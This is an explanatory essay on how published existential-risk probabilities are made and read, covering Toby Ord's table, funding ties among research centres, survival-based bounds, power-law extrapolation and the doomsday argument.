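# Numerical estimates of existential risk: how they are made, whether they are valid, and how catastrophic-risk specialists treat them

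## What existential-risk estimates are and who produces them

An existential-risk estimate is a probability that humanity will die out, or will permanently lose most of its prospects, within a stated period. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published such estimates since the 1990s, some for all causes together and some for single sources such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence. The best known is Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century, from his book *The Precipice* (2020). A Cambridge review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), collected 67 quantified claims about thirteen kinds of hazard, though the claims do not all refer to the same outcome.

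### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope and intensity. A disaster's scope may be one person, a local group or the whole of humankind. Its intensity is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which excludes genocide (terminal but local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global but endurable).

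A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, even if humanity later recovers. Authors often set the threshold at a tenth of the population, although a Cambridge review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that the term has no single precise definition. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse without recovery. "Existential risk" means the chance of such a catastrophe, or a particular threat that could cause one.

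A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if societies later rebuilt. A worldwide totalitarian regime that never fell would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, an example given in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*. Extinction, in one sense, need not be a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers the possibility that *Homo sapiens* disappears by gradually evolving into something else. Estimates of "extinction" normally concern humanity ending without successors, but few authors say so.

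The wider definitions include futures that readers might not expect. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) included any "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development, including a failure ever to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that this definition would cover a humanity that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress. Greaves adds a question of timing, which arises when civilisation collapses and the survivors may or may not rebuild. Judged by the final outcome, the collapse is existential only if they never rebuild. It may count as soon as it happens if the test is instead how far it lowers what one could expect of the future.

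Two estimates of "existential risk" can therefore differ because the people who made them disagree about how likely the same event is, or because they are estimating different events. The 2025 Cambridge review covers only scenarios that involve extinction and then treats the two terms as interchangeable. Some of the claims that Beard and colleagues collected concern extinction, some concern a collapse or a global catastrophe, and others don't specify the severity.

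### Frequency and credence

Most published estimates of existential risk are credences, numbers that express how strongly someone believes an event will happen. This is the Bayesian view of probability. Frequentists define probability as the rate at which an event has occurred over many observations, and human extinction has no past cases to count. Beard and colleagues find that Bayesian notions dominate the field, while frequencies are more common in public health.

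Some estimates start from a count of past events, such as asteroid impacts. The record gives a rate of impacts, but not of impacts that end humanity. To estimate the latter, the analyst has to judge how deadly an impact of a given size would be and whether the past rate still holds. The resulting probability is a credence based partly on an observed frequency.

A credence can still answer to evidence. A Bayesian begins with a prior, the probability that he or she assigns before seeing the evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

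P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given that evidence. In an invented example, one person gives a 10% probability to the claim that a certain threat is real, and another gives it 0.1%. Both then learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person moves to about 53% and the second to about 1%, so they remain far apart. After five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, both would be at 99% or higher, and their starting probabilities, or priors, would hardly matter. Evidence about human extinction is too sparse for this to happen, so, as Beard and colleagues observe, priors carry disproportionate weight in the result.

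There is also no market price to consult. Bostrom called the probability he had in mind the "best current subjective estimate" and noted that, for other subjects, betting odds might provide one. He pointed out that odds on extinction would be useless because anyone who bet on it and won would not be alive to collect the winnings.

Credences also depend on what the people who give them expect others to do. Beard and colleagues generally read the estimates as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect this assumption overstates the danger because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though economic development could also make global systems more fragile. An estimate may also change the risk by persuading people to act.

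### The movement, the field and the research centres

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Ord was one of its founders. He also co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they consider effective, as Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The movement has given large sums to research on existential risk, chiefly through Open Philanthropy, which the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded.

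Existential-risk studies is the field that studies human extinction, civilisational collapse and global catastrophe. Its researchers try to identify the threats, trace their causes, work out what is at stake morally and find ways to prevent them. Beard and colleagues include in the field the staff of a few dedicated institutes and anyone elsewhere who consciously directs their research towards these aims. They add that many of the sources in their review come from researchers in neither group.

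Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, using a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university. Elon Musk later donated, and Open Philanthropy became the largest donor. Open Philanthropy made two major grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, according to the institute's final report, as quoted in a comment on Pablo's forum post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Ord wrote *The Precipice* while he worked at the institute. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement lists effective altruism among the ideas it helped germinate.

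The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn, who made his money from Skype, supplied the seed funding. According to the centre's *CSER funding update*, the next two sponsors were Victoria Elenowitz, who managed an angel-investment fund, and Matt Wage, whom the centre described as a member of "the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours".

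The third centre has different origins. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the discipline's main professional society, and in 2011 founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank in the United States. Its *2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a yearly budget of about $400,000, and it has never had more than five staff. Barrett's departure for a government post in late 2024 left Baum as the only member of the core team. In the *2024 Annual Report* (2024) he took responsibility for the institute's small size, but noted that the people around it were more interested in work on specific risks than in comparing risks. Baum's website (2026) shows that the institute was still publishing that year.

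The three institutes share funders, and their researchers work together. Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, was also a prominent donor to the Oxford one, according to Fortune (2020), and he gave the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute $209,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By mid-2022 that fund had given nearly $250,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute, over $200,000 to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and nearly $450,000 to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, according to their entries on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. The Oxford institute's share was small compared with its grants from Open Philanthropy, but the amount given to Baum's institute exceeded its 2021 budget. Baum also sits on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, and *Democratising Risk* was written by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, then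 at the Cambridge centre.

### Who counts as outside effective altruism

These ties make it hard to say who is outside the effective altruism movement, because people can take part in its events and discussions without belonging to it. The Cambridge centre posted its *Four Month Report* on the EA Forum, and Baum's institute posted its *2018-2019 Updates* there. Baum has also spoken to effective altruism groups in New York and Washington, but neither the posts nor the talks make either institution part of the movement.

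Funding is far too broad a criterion. It would include nearly everyone at the three centres, as well as Greaves's survey of definitions, which appeared at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Open Philanthropy made four general-support grants to that institute between 2021 and 2023, totalling more than $11 million. The criterion would also include opponents of the movement's ideas, since Cremer co-wrote her critique at an institute whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. Employment is no better a criterion, because the institute where Cremer wrote her critique also employed Ord.

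A fourth way to draw the boundary is by intellectual approach. Cremer and Kemp describe a "techno-utopian approach" that they regard as the field's founding paradigm. It combines transhumanism (the view that moving beyond present human biology has value), total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the total well-being in the universe) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can outweigh those on the present). They call this an ideal type and say that not every publication that draws on it accepts all of it. A more serious problem is that counting only those who reject the approach as outsiders decides in advance what outsiders think of it.

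A workable rule goes by what an author has publicly said and done:

- An author is **inside** effective altruism if he or she has publicly identified with the movement, or has founded or led an organisation that belongs to it or helped to start it.
- Every other author is **outside**. One who has left the movement counts as outside for later work.
- An outside author has **ties** if, at the time of the work, the author's employer or the study itself had taken money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

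This rule classifies Ord as inside, and Bostrom too, because of the institute he led. Kemp is outside with ties, as is Baum, whose own biography does not mention effective altruism. A volcanologist or epidemiologist with none of these funders is outside without ties. A tie does not prove that money shaped a finding, and *Democratising Risk* is a good reason not to assume it did. But when several authors share donors, boards and colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected authors.

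### Why the numbers matter

People use these figures mainly to choose between causes. Beard and colleagues argue that risks must be quantified to set priorities for research and prevention, and to make decisions that trade one risk against another, such as those about technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Effective altruists usually compare causes by expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Because the future could contain an enormous number of people, even a small reduction in the chance of losing it can have a higher expected value than saving millions of lives today.

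According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of it concerned with existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. These totals do not show that probability estimates determined how the money was divided. In its overview of the field, Open Philanthropy also asked who else was working on the problem. The risk estimates have reached governments too. Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, quoted Ord in his 2021 address to the United Nations General Assembly.

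A comparison between two existential risks depends mostly on their probabilities, because the value of the future is roughly the same for both. Suppose two programmes cost the same and each would remove a tenth of the risk it addresses. If one risk is ten times as probable as the other, money spent on it does ten times as much good by this calculation. If the higher probability is a tenfold overestimate, the two programmes are equal, and any larger overestimate reverses the ranking.

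## Reading a published table and working out each source's share

Anyone who ranks causes by expected value needs a probability for each one. The best-known set is Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*, where Ord estimated the chance that each of eleven sources would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, a group that worked on existential risk, transcribed the rows for a public database of such estimates. The last column converts the estimates to percentages.

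| Source | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| *Total natural risk* | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
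| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| *Total existential risk* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Anthropogenic risks come from human activity. Ord counts even pandemics of natural origin among them, because air travel and other modern conditions have changed how diseases spread. Unaligned artificial intelligence is AI whose goals conflict with human values. The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, as Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

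Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. He means them to give the right order of magnitude, and each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". These two caveats are nearly equivalent, since rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most 3.2 (the square root of ten). A factor of 3 gives a range from about 3% to 30% for AI and from about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. The ranges overlap, so pandemics might be the larger risk even within Ord's margins of error. Aird still found the caption surprisingly confident. He thought that one might not know the order of magnitude even after years of research, although asteroid impacts at least have relevant evidence and well-established models.

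A reader can ask of this table, or of any other published figure, which event it is about, what period it covers, how people are assumed to respond to the danger, and whose judgement it is.

### Which event

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He gives no separate figure for extinction. On his view it must be less likely than 1 in 6, but readers can't work out from the table how much less.

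Reports often treat the figure as a chance of extinction anyway. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, by the data scientist Steven Stern (2023), uses Ord's term once and then treats the rows as odds of extinction. It contrasts Ord's 1 in 1 million for asteroids with the scientist Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate of 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level impact in the next century. Part of that gap may come from the definitions, since an impact that left survivors but permanently ended civilisation would count towards Ord's figure but not Salotti's.

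The same mistake occurs in research papers. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists several of Ord's rows as the chances of threats "actually causing human extinction". Ord may have encouraged this by speaking more loosely elsewhere, as when he told a University of Oxford alumni publication that there was about a 1 in 6 chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years". Some journalists avoid the mistake. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* kept "existential catastrophe" in its headline and explained that the deaths of billions were probably much more likely than the outcomes Ord was estimating.

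Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is for an existential catastrophe resulting from nuclear war, and it would be a mistake to read it as the chance of the war itself. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, which is fifty times as high.

Row labels need the same care. In a passage on dangers that persist from year to year, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives "the risk from pandemics" as about 1 in 10,000. That is Ord's figure for naturally arising pandemics, and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times as high.

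The label on the largest row is unclear. Most of Ord's discussion of AI concerns a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a gradual slide into a world run by AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 included these two routes. If it doesn't, and Ord thinks they carry substantial risk, then he thinks the total risk from AI is higher than his table suggests.

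### Which period

Probabilities for different periods need converting before anyone can compare them. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *P* over *n* years corresponds to an annual probability *p* as follows:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 over a century comes to about 0.18% a year. Dividing by 100 gives 0.17%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut fails for larger risks and longer periods. At 1 in 6 per century, the risk over ten centuries is 84%, whereas multiplying by ten would give an impossible 167%.

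Converting estimates to the same time period can reverse their ranking. The philosopher John Leslie suggested in 1996 that humanity had perhaps a 70% chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries. The implied 30% risk comes to about 6.9% a century, which is well below Ord's 17% for one century.

A well-known annual figure comes from the Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government on climate change. The Review held that the main ethical reason to give less weight to the welfare of future people was that they might never exist, and it used a rate of 0.1% a year to represent this possibility. Over a century that amounts to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, a little over half of Ord's total. But the Review assumed the 0.1% because its economic model needed a discount rate. It did not try to measure the risk of extinction, so the 9.5% is not one of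 its findings. Aird left the number out of his database because it "was not actually meant as an estimate".

The formulas also assume that the risk is spread evenly over time. This is reasonable for asteroids, which are about as likely to strike in one year as in another, but it fits AI poorly. The danger from AI depends on when someone builds a sufficiently powerful system, so the risk may be negligible for years and then high for a short time. An annual average of Ord's total is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

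End dates vary too. Ord's century runs to 2120, while many other estimates stop at 2100.

### Which human response, and whose judgement

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 assumes that people will respond to the growing risks with substantial efforts to reduce them. He wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher without this assumption. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and said he expected us to remove one before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, this implies a risk of about 1 in 3 without the extra effort. Beard and colleagues read most estimates in the field as assuming business as usual, so another author who gives 1 in 6 may be a good deal less alarmed than Ord.

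The allowance also complicates comparisons between sources. Ord may give a threat a low figure partly because he expects governments and researchers to bring it under control. A funder who stopped supporting that work because the figure was low would undermine the assumption behind the figure.

The figures in the table are the credences of one philosopher, Ord, who formed them from his own research and, for AI, partly from surveys of experts. He intends them as more than a private opinion, since he defines the probability of a catastrophe as "the credence humanity should have" in light of the best evidence. People who share much of his outlook still arrive at very different numbers. Will MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, put existential risk in the twenty-first century at about 1%. In a *Critical review of The Precipice* (2020), James Fodor accused Ord of dramatically overestimating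 the two largest named risks. Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. He added that nobody should take his own figures very seriously, since he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed.

### Each source's share

The eleven rows add up to about 19%, which is more than Ord's stated total of 16.7%. Adding is correct only if no two of the catastrophes could both occur. If the sources are independent, one multiplies the chances of escaping each of them and subtracts the result from 1:

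1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × …) ≈ 17.8%

The dots stand for the seven smaller rows. The remaining gap between 17.8% and 16.7% is small enough to put down to rounding.

A source's share of risk is its own probability divided by the total, so it depends on which total one uses.

| Source | Share of stated total (16.7%) | Share of the sum (19%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 60% | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 20% | 18% |
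| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 20% | 18% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 12% | 11% |
| Nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics and all natural risks | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both columns follow from Ord's figures, but the shares of the stated total add up to 114%. The sum of the individual estimates is the better denominator for comparing sources, because its shares add up to 100% apart from rounding. So a claim that AI accounts for 60% of existential risk and a claim that it accounts for 53% may come from the same estimates.

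Assuming the sources are independent, making AI perfectly safe would remove its row and lower the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, a cut of about 51%. Neither percentage above measures this cut. The cut is less than 53% because, in some futures where AI would have caused a catastrophe, another source would have caused one anyway.

Quoting the shares to two digits also greatly overstates their stability. If AI's figure is divided or multiplied by 3, the factor Ord allows for error, and the others stay the same, AI's share of the sum ranges from 27% to 77%. If Fodor's two figures replace Ord's, the sum drops to 5.7% and AI's share to under 1%. About 94% of that smaller sum comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which are the hardest to check.

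These fractions matter because people may use them to divide money. Ord suggests that, where risks are equally tractable, an ideal global portfolio would allocate resources to each in proportion to its share of the total risk. Under that rule, reducing AI risk would receive a hundred times as much as reducing the risk from nuclear war.

### When risks overlap or feed each other

The rule works only if each catastrophe has one source. Suppose that, of Ord's 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics, two percentage points describe the same event, in which an AI system designs a pathogen and releases it. The combined risk is then 11.3%, not 13.3%. That total stays the same however the analyst classifies the shared event, but pandemics make up 12% of it if the event is counted under AI and 29% if it is counted under pandemics.

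The total also depends on how much the risks overlap. Using Ord's estimate for each row, total risk could be as high as 19%, if the catastrophes never coincide, or as low as 10%, if all the others occur only in futures where AI also causes one.

Ord uses the term "risk factors" for conditions that raise the chance of catastrophe from other sources without causing one directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives the example of a war that leads countries to use weapons of mass destruction or to develop new and more dangerous ones. Great-power war has no row in the table, but Ord guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk over the century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or about seventeen times his figure for nuclear war.

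Climate change has a row, at 0.1%. But in an interview Ord guessed that its effect as a risk factor was somewhat larger, between 0.1% and 1%, partly because it adds to international tension and takes up effort that could go to other problems. If he meant percentage points, as Aird thinks he must have, eliminating climate change could lower total risk by several times the figure in its row. Someone who read its 0.6% share as the benefit of solving climate change would therefore underestimate that benefit, even if they accepted all of Ord's numbers. Some specialists reject the division of risk by source.

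### Aird's database

Ord's table is easier to judge beside other estimates, and Aird's database puts many of them in one place. Aird took many of the entries from the review by Beard and colleagues and the rest from sources including Ord's book, interviews and web articles. In the post announcing the database, *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), he observed that people kept citing one informal survey from 2008, and he expected Ord's figures to replace it as the usual citation. He hoped that a range of numbers would keep readers from anchoring on a single source, which means shifting their own judgement towards the first figure they see.

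Aird warns on the front sheet, which he last updated in May 2023, that most estimates within a category "are not of exactly the same thing". They may cover different periods, or one may concern extinction and another existential catastrophe. They are also unlikely to be independent, because many of the estimators had probably talked to each other or seen each other's figures.

The entries for AI support his point. Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe by 2120. The 2008 survey's median of 5% is for human extinction by 2100. The 5% from a 2017 survey of AI researchers is for a long-run outcome that is "extremely bad", with extinction as an example and no end date. Another 10%, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is the amount by which a failure to align AI lowers the expected value of the future, not the probability of an event. Christiano said that he had made the number up.

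CSER's *Key concepts*, the Cambridge centre's guide to Aird's database and the original review, advises researchers not to repeat the estimates as facts and to be cautious about using them in public, where others can easily sensationalise them. It also warns against combining estimates without checking how they might interact. An adapted copy of Aird's spreadsheet illustrates the danger by converting eight estimates of total risk to a common period and averaging them, which gives a mean of 18.2% per century and a median of 17.6%. These averages are close to Ord's 1 in 6 but don't strongly confirm it, because the eight figures range from about 1% to 51% and one of them is Ord's own. The estimates also measure different things. The highest comes from Martin Rees's estimate of the odds that present civilisation will survive the century, and another refers to global catastrophic risk.

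## Estimating from past events

With no past human extinctions to count, some researchers estimate the risk from how long humans have already survived. Others study smaller disasters and extrapolate to ones that would kill nearly everyone. The doomsday argument, the most controversial method, uses only the present age of the species.

### How survival limits natural risk

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been high all that time, humans would probably have died out long ago. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to set an upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes together. Their method does not require a list of hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. Such a list might omit hazards that science has yet to discover, but the limit includes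 them because early humans were exposed to them too.

Suppose the risk of extinction is *m* in every year. The chance of surviving any one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving 200,000 of them is:

(1 − m)^200,000

If m is 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving is about 0.0000006, or 1 in 1.6 million, so the record almost rules out a natural risk that high. If m is 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving is about 10%. Events with a 10% chance are common, so the record makes a risk above 1 in 87,000 only somewhat implausible. Over a century, the two annual rates amount to risks of about 0.7% and 0.1%.

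The 10% is the probability of surviving if the risk is 1 in 87,000. It does not justify 90% confidence that the risk is lower, because under Bayes' theorem that confidence also depends on a prior.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeated the calculation with several starting points:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
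|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, and the genus survived through only one of them. Every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the origin of life, so an analyst could keep lowering the limit by extending the record further back.

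Other species provide a base rate that avoids this problem. After correcting for gaps in the fossil record, researchers put the typical lifespan of a species in the human family at about 970,000 years. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Both figures suggest a yearly risk of roughly one in a million, which matches Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks. Ord's estimate isn't independent support, because he co-wrote the paper with Snyder-Beattie. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the paper's funders, according to the *Author Correction* (2019). Such ties matter less here than they would for a set of credences, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

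### Bounds and estimates

The figure of 1 in 87,000 is an upper bound, so the true risk could be anywhere below it. An estimate is a claim about where the risk lies, and people who confuse it with a bound can overstate or understate the risk.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found this confusion in the safety case for a US particle collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of strange matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists replied that if such particles can exist, natural collisions between cosmic rays and heavy nuclei should produce them too. One group derived a limit on the risk from the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years. The other used the observed rate of supernovae to conclude that the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run was below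 2 in 100 million.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that such a bound "tells us nothing about the actual value of the risk". The risk might well be zero, and he thought it was if current theory was correct. But anyone relying on the bound alone has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the bound allows. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million corresponds to an expected 120 deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people.

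The physicists had been less careful. The group that used supernovae wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, although their bound allowed a chance of about 63% that it would destroy the Earth in that time. The group that used the Moon described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. He added that the bounds depended on assumptions about how strangelets would behave, and that neither group had said how confident it was in them.

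Kent's test can be applied to natural extinction too. With eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 corresponds to about 570,000 expected deaths a year, so the most secure survival bound can't show that natural risks are negligible. The evidence that they are small comes mainly from the tighter bounds and from the lifespans of other species. Because 1 in 14,000 is an upper bound, someone who quotes it as the actual chance of natural extinction may be overstating the risk a hundredfold.

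### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, but a funder usually wants a figure for one cause. An analyst can count how often the dangerous event has happened or, if it never has, estimate its frequency from smaller events of the same kind by assuming that their sizes follow a regular pattern.

For deaths in wars and terrorist attacks, the usual choice is a power law. In its simplest form, the probability that an event kills at least *x* people is:

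P(deaths ≥ x) = x^(−a)

The exponent *a* determines how quickly large events become rare. If *a* is 0.5, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event about 3.2 times less likely (the square root of ten). An attack that kills at least a thousand people is then about 32 times less likely than one that kills at least one person. The likelihood falls by the same factor from 10 deaths to 10,000 as from 10,000 to 10 million, which lets an analyst project far beyond the recorded cases.

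Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used a power law to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They called the method "naive power law extrapolation" and applied it separately to biological attacks and to wars, taking the exponents from earlier studies.

| Step | Biological attacks | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 1 | About 1 every 2 years |
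| Exponent *a* | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Chance that an event kills more than 5 billion people | 0.000014 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that biological weapons are the cause | Already assumed | 10% |
| Chance that extinction follows | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1.4 in a million | 5 in 10 million |

The frequency of wars comes from a list of 97 fought between 1820 and 1997. Millett and Snyder-Beattie based the 10% figure for biological weapons loosely on history, since states had used or developed them in the major conflicts since 1900. The 10% chance that extinction follows is an assumption about how societies might break down after losing most of their people, and no data support it.

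Together, the two results imply a risk of about 1 in 5,300 over a century. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is more than 170 times as high, although it also covers catastrophes short of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered their calculation conservative because the record predates technology that could make advanced weapons much easier to build. They also warned that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

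Data on biological attacks are very sparse. One report used for the estimate lists 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The crimes caused one death, and the only terrorist incident that killed anyone was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The formula assigns every event at least one death, but the rate of one attack a year includes attacks that killed nobody, which pushes the estimate up. If the rate covered only the deadly incidents in that report, it would be about one every twenty years, and the estimated risk from attacks would fall about twentyfold.

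The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 divides the chance of five billion deaths by about nine, and a few dozen small incidents are too little data to determine which value is right. There is little reason to expect one curve to fit every scale. The formula gives a small probability to an attack that kills 100 billion people, far more than are alive, so it must fail at some point. It may fail at much smaller death tolls, because a disease that could kill billions would have to reach remote populations and overcome medical countermeasures, obstacles that don't matter to someone sending anthrax by post.

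These uncertainties affect the most important part of the curve, which covers the deadliest events. With an exponent of 0.5, events ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare, so they account for roughly three times as many expected deaths. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from disasters larger than any on record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took this as a reason to concentrate on preventing the worst attacks. It is also why small errors in fitting the curve can change the conclusion so much.

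Analysts sometimes disagree about which probability distribution to fit to past events. Beard and colleagues describe work on influenza that assumes an exponential distribution, in which very large death tolls are much rarer than under a power law. They also report a disagreement about the chance of another solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859. Love compared his result with another researcher's and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

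### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method that needs no data on disasters. He traced the idea to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He had no reason to think his visit came at a special moment in the Wall's history, so he reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was there during the middle half of its lifetime. If so, the Wall would last at least another two years and eight months and at most another 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

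Gott applied the same reasoning to humanity in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle here is the assumption that the present is not a special time. Under this assumption, there is a 95% chance that we are living in the middle 95% of human history, which excludes the first and last 2.5%.

- If one-fortieth of human history has passed, thirty-nine fortieths remain, and the future is 39 times as long as the past.
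- If thirty-nine fortieths have passed, one-fortieth remains, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past.

Gott took humanity to be 200,000 years old and therefore gave it a 95% chance of lasting between about 5,100 (200,000 ÷ 39) and 7.8 million (200,000 × 39) more years. More generally, his rule gives anything a 1/(1 + *Y*) chance of lasting at least another *Y* times its present age. For humanity, this means a risk of extinction in the next hundred years of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

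The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the rule leaves out everything else people know. He imagined a stranger who interrupts a woman's 50th birthday party. By Gott's rule, she has a one in three chance of living past 150, which nobody would accept because people know how long humans live.

The argument fails once the observer knows the thing's age. If someone picks an ongoing thing at a random time without learning its age, there is a 95% chance that it is in the middle 95% of its existence. But once they learn that it is 50 years old, they need to compare it with other things that have reached the age of 50. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that the forecast then depends entirely on the observer's prior for total lifespans, excluding those shorter than the current age, and that the Copernican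 principle adds nothing further.

Gott's rule follows from one particular prior, under which something of any age has an even chance of reaching twice that age. Caves would use the rule only for something with no identifiable timescale. Gott defended its use for humanity on similar grounds, arguing that there are no actuarial data on other intelligent species. But there are data on other human species, other mammals, impacts and eruptions, and they are more informative than humanity's age alone.

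Gott later tested his 95% formula on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, and reported in *Space Longevity* that it had succeeded for 94.55% of them. On Caves's analysis, this is roughly the result to expect from a large group observed at an arbitrary moment. It doesn't show that the formula works for a particular leader whose time in office is known, or for humanity, which is also a single case of known age.

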